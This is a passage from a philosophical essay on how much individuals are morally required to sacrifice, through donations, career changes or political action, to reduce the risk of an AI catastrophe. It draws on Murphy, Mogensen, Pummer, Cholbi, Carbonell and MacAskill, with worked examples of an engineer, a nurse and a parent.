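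Suppose, for example, that the multiplier starts at 100 and doubles with every $20,000 a person gives up. If Lisa saves one child a day, she may stop once she has lost about $124,000 and saved about 620 children. But if she could then save another child by ruining a $20 shirt, she must do so, because that rescue does 73,000 times as much good as it costs her.

| Limit | After $124,000, must Lisa lose another $200 to save a child? | Must she ruin a $20 shirt? |
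|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 100 | yes | yes |
| Fair share (Murphy) | no, if others should have saved the rest | no, on the same condition |
| Fixed cap below $124,000 | no | no |
| Growing multiplier (Pummer) | no | yes |

How much Ruth must give also depends on what the money achieves. With the same invented figures, she may stop giving to the shelter after about $26,000, but she would have to give about $86,000 to option C before stopping. On Kosonen's conservative estimate of what safety money achieves, one gift would be enough, and on Jones's baseline she wouldn't have to give at all. Her money counts toward the total whether or not it saves anyone, because the sacrifice itself strengthens her permission to stop.

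The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, conversely, people who have wrongly done little for others may have a weaker excuse now. It mentions people who retire after working mostly for themselves and feel they should give something back. The entry also counts sacrifices you will make later, which seems risky. Someone could put off helping for years because they plan to be generous at 60, and an AI catastrophe might come first.

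### If most of the people at stake aren't born yet

The debate about limits has mostly concerned what rich people owe to poor people alive today. Andreas Mogensen challenged this focus in a 2019 talk, *What does the future ask of us?*, and in the paper *Moral demands and the far future* (2021). If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for the next billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare should then care much more about the long-term future than about present poverty.

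Mogensen argues that a similar conclusion follows even if only miserable lives affect how good the future is. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after a short life of suffering, affects about one newborn in 320,000. Among 10¹⁶ people, that would be about 31 billion children. However, this theory gives priority to preventing suffering rather than extinction, and preventing extinction could even increase the number of miserable lives.

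His first point about limits is that permissions to favour yourself would have to be absurdly strong. If you could lower the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point by dying, you would save 100 million lives in expectation. You could refuse only if you were allowed to count your own life as worth more than 100 million strangers' lives. But if we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction saves 80 lives, and you could refuse if you were allowed to count your life 100 times as much as a stranger's. So nearly all of the demand comes from people who don't exist yet. On the Non-Requiring View that Mogensen describes in *Staking Our Future*, the happy lives among them can't create a duty.

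Next he considers the defence that utilitarianism is demanding only because the world is in such a bad state. Elizabeth Ashford, for example, blames the constant emergency of extreme poverty. Mogensen answers with a model from economics, based on work by Frank Ramsey, in which everyone in a generation is equally rich and there is no emergency. The share of output that each generation should save is roughly

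(*r* − δ) / (η × *r*)

where *r* is the return on savings, δ is the chance of extinction in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With *r* at 4%, δ at 0.1% and η at 1, people must save 97.5% of what they produce. If η is 2, they need save only about 49%. But then a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for someone with a hundredth of your income as it does for you, instead of 100 times, so you would owe today's poor far more.

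That is a good answer to Ashford about saving, but it applies less clearly to AI. The danger from AI comes from one technology that people are developing very quickly, and that seems like a clear case of an emergency.

Mogensen's third point is that Murphy's idea has the opposite effect when applied to saving for the future: if everyone does their part, each person's share is huge, rather than small as it is with poverty. This is because what you save keeps earning returns only if later generations save too. If your grandchildren are going to spend everything, you have much less reason to save. Mogensen considers whether we might owe less because our ancestors didn't save enough, but Murphy's limit assumes full compliance only "from that point on".

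Similarly, how much good it does to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on how long humanity would last afterward. If humanity then faced a 10% risk of extinction every decade, it would last about another century on average. If later generations reduced that risk to 0.1% per decade, it would last about 10,000 years, so preventing the catastrophe would achieve much more. The difference is far smaller for people alive now, most of whom will be dead within a century.

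Finally, Mogensen discusses David Sobel's complaint that the demandingness objection ignores people who don't get help. If Ruth is allowed to keep her money, somebody may freeze, which is a much heavier burden than losing $6,000. Mogensen thinks this complaint fails for the far future, because the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that anyone bears the burden of our neglect. Utilitarianism also burdens the people at the shelter if it requires Ruth to stop helping them. But when the catastrophe threatens people alive today, Sobel's complaint keeps some force, because refusing to fund option C leaves each of them slightly less safe.

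### When your own life is at stake

It may seem that a limit designed for poverty relief shouldn't apply to AI risk, because an AI catastrophe would also kill the donor. Part of what Ruth gives would protect her own life and the friendships and projects that Cullity's limit allows her to keep.

The danger to your own life is a weak reason to give more by yourself, but a strong reason to support a tax for AI safety. If Ruth has 40 years left, a gift that cuts her risk of death by one in a billion gains her a little over a second of life in expectation, and she gives up the equivalent of 60 days to make it. If a billion people each pay $60 to lower the risk by one percentage point, someone with 40 years left gains about 146 days in expectation and gives up the equivalent of less than one. Joining such a scheme would be in nearly everyone's interest and hardly a sacrifice.

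AI risk may also differ from poverty in having an end. If the dangerous period lasts ten years, a donor who gives $6,000 a year gives $60,000 in total and can then stop. A person could accept that for an emergency and still object to giving at the same rate for life.

Suppose Ruth has already given $60,000 to the shelter when she first hears about AI risk. Under a lifetime cap of $50,000, she owes nothing more, whatever the new danger is. Under the growing multiplier, she may stop giving to the shelter but would have to make about five gifts to option C, assuming it does eight times as much good. The second answer is more plausible, because having done a lot is a good reason to turn down ordinary requests but shouldn't settle in advance what you would owe in a much worse emergency.

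### No duty to help at all

Davis thinks this search for a moderate limit is a mistake. He defends rights minimalism, the view that you must not interfere with other people and must meet the responsibilities you have voluntarily taken on, but have no other duties to help. He thinks other people's needs can justify enormous sacrifices, and he calls effective altruists moral heroes, but he denies that those needs ever give you a requiring reason, one that could make helping obligatory.

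Davis draws on a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a woman will die unless the actor Henry Fonda lays his cool hand on her brow. She has no right to make him fly across the country to do it. If he is already in the room, refusing would be indecent, but Thomson argued that the woman still has no right to his help, because it would be shocking for a right to fade away as it gets harder to respect. Davis concludes that Fonda has no duty to help in either case.

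Davis thinks our intuitions about aid are almost worthless as evidence, though most people will disagree. Self-interest makes us too easy on ourselves, the wish to look good pushes us the other way, and party politics adds further distortion. He would have us choose a theory on other grounds and accept what it implies, whether it demands extreme sacrifice or none. He adds that even moderate views can have frightening implications. For example, Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith accept that you would have to let an evil billionaire murder you if he would end world poverty in exchange.

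A moderate can answer the billionaire by setting an absolute limit on sacrifice. The best reply to Davis, though, is that moderate views needn't imply that anything fades away as the journey gets longer. As in Pummer's Costless Rescue and Costly Rescue, the woman's need gives Fonda the same requiring reason wherever he is, and only his permitting reason not to go grows with the distance. This isn't an arbitrary compromise, since we also think we may break a promise to avoid a disaster but not to avoid a short walk.

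Davis's own account of duty also raises a problem for his view. He favours the idea that an act is wrong only if somebody else could stop it without violating the rights of the person doing it. If Fonda stood beside the bed with his arms folded, it is hard to believe that the woman's friends would violate his rights by taking his hand and putting it on her brow for a moment. Davis could call that another unreliable intuition. But while party politics may well distort what people think about foreign aid, it can hardly explain why nearly everyone would condemn someone who watched a child drown to keep their shoes dry.

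Even if Davis is right, some people have duties concerning AI. Someone who takes a job preventing accidents at an AI company has accepted responsibility for doing so. Ruth hasn't, so she would have no duty to help with AI safety. A government might still be entitled to tax her $60 for it, since Davis defends her rights over her body but leaves open what rights she has over her money.

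## Whether anyone must change careers to reduce AI risk

Ruth can give $6,000 to AI safety and return to her usual life the next morning. A career in AI safety may last decades, and it will shape what a person knows, who their friends are and how they see themselves. Changing careers is also hard to undo. A violinist who leaves her orchestra at 30 may find at 45 that no orchestra will hire her, whereas a donor who changes her mind can fund something else next winter.

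### What a career costs

In the running example, a career in AI safety saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If each of those people has 40 years left, that is 320,000 years of life. With a multiplier of 100, you would have to accept any sacrifice up to 3,200 years of your own life. Nobody has that many years to lose, so on this view you would have to take the career however miserable it made you.

This result depends on adding up everyone's chances. The career gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, and you would have to give up at most about 13 seconds to give one stranger that chance. The result also depends on a hopeful estimate of how many lives the career saves. If a career achieves as much as a thousand $6,000 donations, it saves about 480 lives on Kosonen's conservative figure and about four on Jones's baseline. To save four lives, you would have to give up at most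 about a year and seven months.

If you accept the figure of 8,000 and still want to refuse to change careers, you need another kind of limit, such as a multiplier that grows with how much you have already sacrificed. With the figures from Lisa's case, you would then have to see the whole career through only if you lost less than about five years of good life in total by doing so.

Many careers would involve a smaller sacrifice than that. Most people have to work anyway, so the sacrifice is only how much worse the new career is for you than the one you would have chosen. If 40 years of safety research would be a tenth worse for you than 40 years of something else, you lose the equivalent of four years. A limit on sacrifice might therefore not excuse you. Some philosophers argue instead that a career is a special kind of choice.

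### Careers and marriages

Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry. In his example, Stella adores Truman and proposes to him, and her family and friends hope he will accept. He likes her, but not enough for the marriage to be good for him. More people will be devastated if he refuses than if he accepts, yet he plainly doesn't have to marry her. Cholbi calls this an identity-based choice because Truman is also choosing what sort of person to become. Cholbi thinks the same is true of careers, so we may largely choose the one we want as long as we avoid careers that are wrong in themselves, such as being an assassin.

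But Stella's family would lose only a wedding if Truman refused. If the marriage would end a war, as royal families sometimes hoped, it is less clear that he could refuse. Cholbi could reply that we would admire him for accepting but would not think anyone could demand it. That is plausible for marriage, but ten years of well-paid research intrudes much less on your life than ten years with a spouse you don't love.

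Lange, in *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?*, gives another defence of keeping a career you already have. A fountain pen you have used for 15 years can be worth keeping even if a new one would write better, and Lange thinks a career can gain value for you in the same way. This defence is stronger for someone who has played the violin for 20 years than for a student who has just started. A reader objected that trying to be a good person is also a long-standing project, so the argument could favour switching. Lange concludes only that we may change slowly.

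Cholbi is stricter about jobs than about careers. A career is a type of work, such as professional football, and a job is a particular position, such as playing for Barcelona. Cholbi thinks your job should let you do your fair share to improve the world, in roughly Murphy's sense, though people with comfortable lives and many options have larger shares. If you can't find such a job, you can make up the difference by volunteering or giving.

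In Cholbi's example, Gina, a biochemist, can do laboratory research that she would enjoy or lobby for the approval of a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi thinks she is free to choose the laboratory. If she had to take the lobbying job, she would also have to take every similar job later, and the drug company could easily hire one of her classmates. But he allows that requiring her to lobby might be reasonable if she would only have to do this once, or if nobody else could do it. Some jobs in AI safety may come close to meeting the second condition.

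### When helping also makes you better off

In *Compensated altruism and moral autonomy*, Pummer considers a case where helping others requires no overall sacrifice. You could spend your career in medicine or music and would enjoy them equally, but medicine pays much more, so you would be better off overall as a doctor. Pummer thinks you may still choose music, even though you would save many lives as a doctor and none as a musician.

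Pummer explains why you may choose music over medicine by appealing to the same autonomy-based permission that might let Ruth choose the shelter. This permission is stronger the more the options differ in what makes them valuable, and the more you care about what is distinctive in the one you choose. Medicine and music differ a great deal. Music doesn't have to be your life's project, but merely preferring it isn't enough, because a preference wouldn't excuse you from pressing a button to save a stranger. If two careers were identical except that you wore red-tinted glasses in one and green-tinted glasses in the other, and only the second saved lives, you would have to choose the second.

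Joe Horton holds, on the contrary, that you ought to spare someone significant harm whenever you can do so without ending up worse off overall and without violating a constraint. Pummer replies with a case in which you can save a stranger by letting a building crush your arms, and will immediately get robotic arms that work better. Saving the stranger would leave you better off, but it seems permissible to keep the arms you were born with.

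That is persuasive about one stranger, but an interest in music less plausibly outweighs 8,000 expected lives, and Pummer says only that the doctor would save "many". He accepts that you might have to take the more helpful work if it would also make you much happier and healthier and bring you many deep friendships, though perhaps not if music were your only passion and you could never return to it.

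Whether someone must change careers to work on AI safety depends a lot on what they would be leaving. A programmer who writes software for orchestras would give up work that is valuable in its own way. An engineer who predicts which adverts people will click on might do very similar work at a safety organisation, so changing jobs would be a smaller sacrifice.

### Who else would do the job

The figure of 8,000 lives is meant to measure the difference you make, which may be much smaller than what you accomplish in your job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, who is offered a charity job in which she would save ten lives a week. If she turns it down, the next-best applicant will save nine, so she adds only one by taking it. If somebody else would achieve 90% of what you would in AI safety, your career saves 800 lives in expectation.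 With a multiplier of 100, that could still require 320 years of sacrifice.

MacAskill ranks careers by how much good they do, and says he is not claiming that anyone must choose the best. But if a duty to help depends on the difference you make, the duty is weaker whenever other people are ready to do the work.

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, roughly 600 of them on technical research, though that count leaves out many people at universities and companies. According to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), LinkedIn found that vacancies related to AI safety rose by 91% in 12 months. The article's examples include jobs protecting children online, so the figure is weak evidence of growth in work on catastrophic risk.

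Pay can be very high. METR's research job advert, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), lists a salary of $285,548 to $503,116. LinkedIn reports that a typical American AI job advert lists about $177,000, and a typical advert outside AI $80,000. METR, which has 35 staff, still struggles to hire. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money it needs but is held back by a lack of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story.

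Many training fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field has plenty of capable beginners and too few experienced people to supervise them. A fellowship can therefore easily replace a beginner who turns down a place, but a job may stay empty if an experienced researcher declines it.

If the applicant you beat takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field still gains a worker because of you. Your contribution is then larger than the difference between what you and she would have achieved in the job you took. MacAskill acknowledges that the effects of replacement can be more complicated than in Sophie's case.

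Some people think replaceability can also justify too much. In a case from Bernard Williams, George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job making them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill answers that integrity can sometimes favour the unpleasant job, as it did for Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. That reply works better for Engels, whose job paid for his cause, than for George, who would make the weapons himself. An engineer who thinks a company's safety team mainly helps it build dangerous AI faster is closer to George.

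### Whether AI will do the research first

A person planning a 40-year career also has to ask how long AI safety will need human researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the study compared each model with the best of them.

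The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same result. Running it cost about a thirtieth as much as hiring the experts. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for another year, the strongest model would be about 37 times as efficient as the best experts.

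This evidence is limited. The 95% interval around 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration. The researchers also chose the problems themselves and picked ones with answers that are easy to check. In safety research, people often have to work out what the problem is, and they may have no quick way to check whether a method would control a system much more capable than any they have tested.

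Still, a safety career that begins now might last three years instead of 40. If its benefits were spread evenly over the 40 years, the first three would save 600 lives in expectation. But if people make the most important decisions about AI during those three years, that period could account for almost all of the 8,000. Either way, you would give up far less than a working life, so objections based on the length of a career would be much weaker.

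### What experts owe

Carbonell (2013) argues in *What We Know and What We Owe* that knowledge can create duties, including duties to stay in a career. In Carbonell's example, a man collapses on a station platform and you can't help because you don't know how to resuscitate him. You happen to take a first-aid course that day, and when another man collapses on your way home, you must try to save him.

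Carbonell's main case is Roz, a surgeon who repairs a rare heart defect in children. Roz isn't burnt out, but she would like to leave medicine to do a doctorate in French literature. Nobody would have blamed her for studying literature from the start, but if she leaves now, some children might die on the way to more distant hospitals. Carbonell thinks Roz may leave only if she first completes the operations she has already taken on, and either finds a comparable replacement or moves to work that does about as much good.

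An experienced safety researcher may be in a similar position, but leaving can also do good. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, and that AI company chiefs contributed by calling for a slowdown. If that attention leads to better laws, Coxon may have done more good by resigning than by staying.

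Carbonell admits that her view might seem to punish excellence. Roz is less free than a classmate who never learned to operate, and a student who foresees this might avoid learning useful skills. Carbonell partly answers this objection by exempting people who haven't yet trained. Esther, a law student in Minnesota, could learn a Hmong dialect and assist refugees who have no other source of help, but she has no duty to. One reason is that a translation program might make interpreters unnecessary before she finishes. Someone now considering training in AI safety has the same reason to doubt that the skills will still be needed when they finish.

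Carbonell thinks trained experts' duties can give way when fulfilling them would wreck a person's health, finances or family life. She accepts that her view is demanding for experts without such an excuse. Those demands are easier to accept when sick children depend on Roz than when one researcher's departure will almost certainly make no difference to anyone's survival.

### An engineer, a nurse and a parent

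Three people all believe the hopeful figures. The first is an engineer who earns $300,000 improving online adverts. A nonprofit that tests AI systems offers her $350,000 for a job that has been empty for six months. The second is a nurse who would have to retrain for two years without pay for perhaps a one-in-20 chance of a research job. The third is a parent who owes $60,000 and could move to a safety organisation only by taking a pay cut of $25,000 a year.

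| View | Must the engineer move? | Must the nurse retrain? | Must the parent move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 100, adding everyone's chances | yes | yes | yes, unless the children come first |
| Cholbi | only if she would otherwise do less than her share, or perhaps if nobody else could do the job | no | no |
| Pummer | probably | no | no |
| Carbonell | yes, if few others could do the job | no | no |

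The engineer has the weakest case for refusing. She would earn more, the work is similar, and nobody else has taken the job. Someone who doesn't think small chances should be added up would say she has only a slight reason to move, but even a slight reason can matter when she has little reason to stay. She could still refuse if she thought the organisation's work would backfire, or if she already gives away a large part of her salary and has therefore done her share.

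The engineer's duty also might not last for life. Carbonell describes Peggy, an anthropologist who knows more than almost anyone about the tribes of Waziristan. The US State Department asks her to spend a year advising it on how to prevent terrorism, and Carbonell suggests she should accept, even though she would prefer to teach. The engineer might similarly owe two years to AI safety and then be free to leave, especially if AI systems can do most of the safety work by then.

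For the nurse, the estimates matter more. A one-in-20 chance of entering the career saves 400 lives in expectation on the hopeful figures, but a fifth of a life on Jones's baseline. With a multiplier of 100, saving a fifth of a life can require her to sacrifice about a month, much less than two years without pay. She would also be leaving patients who need her, and AI might be doing the research by the time she qualified. Her career is part of who she is, and nursing has little in common with research, so Cholbi and Pummer both give her good reasons to stay.

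She may have easier ways to find out whether she could help. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that pay participants, cover their costs or charge nothing. Several are for people changing careers, and most don't require a doctorate. Applying might take an evening, which is far less to ask of her than two years of retraining, though she has little reason to apply if she already knows she wouldn't go.

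The parent's position is different because much of the sacrifice would fall on the children. The children have a claim to the parent's support, and the lenders have a claim to repayment. These claims are requiring reasons to keep the better-paid job, in addition to whatever the parent would personally lose. Even people who think high stakes limit our freedom can allow parents to put their own children first. But if the safety job paid $25,000 more, the debts would be a reason to take it.

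A reader of Lange's essay objected that the debate applies only to an elite, since most people take whatever work they can get. That is true of most of the world's workers, and none of these views gives them a duty to change careers. But the objection doesn't apply to the engineer, who has two job offers.

### Smaller ways to help

People who don't change careers can still give money. MacAskill argues that this often does more good than working for a charity. Someone who earns $150,000 and gives away $100,000 can pay for two charity workers at $50,000 each. Donors can also choose the best charity and switch when they learn of a better one. Using rough guesses about these advantages and about whether someone else would have done the same job anyway, he estimates that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity.

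That estimate assumes charities can easily find good staff, but METR can't. The engineer would also find it hard to replace her work with donations, because at option C's rate she would have to give $6 million, or $150,000 a year for 40 years, to achieve as much as the career. MacAskill recognises that people who take high-paying jobs to give may burn out or pick up their colleagues' more selfish values. He suggests that they announce their plans publicly or sign a legally binding promise to give.

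Money from ordinary donors may have the advantage of depending less on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026) points out in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of the field's funding comes from AI company employees, the OpenAI Foundation and donors who probably have a lot invested in AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, much of that money could disappear at once, but the nurse could go on giving from her salary. However, one of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding might be worth much less after a crash.

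Political action can require even less sacrifice. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists advocacy and US electoral politics as career paths, but anyone can write to a representative, join a campaign or vote with AI policy in mind. Suppose spending an hour on a letter has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the chances add up across 8 billion people, the letter saves 0.008 lives in expectation, and a duty with a multiplier of 100 can require up to about 28 hours of your time for that. The parent could write the letter without missing a debt payment and the nurse without leaving her patients, and neither could object that it would change who they are.
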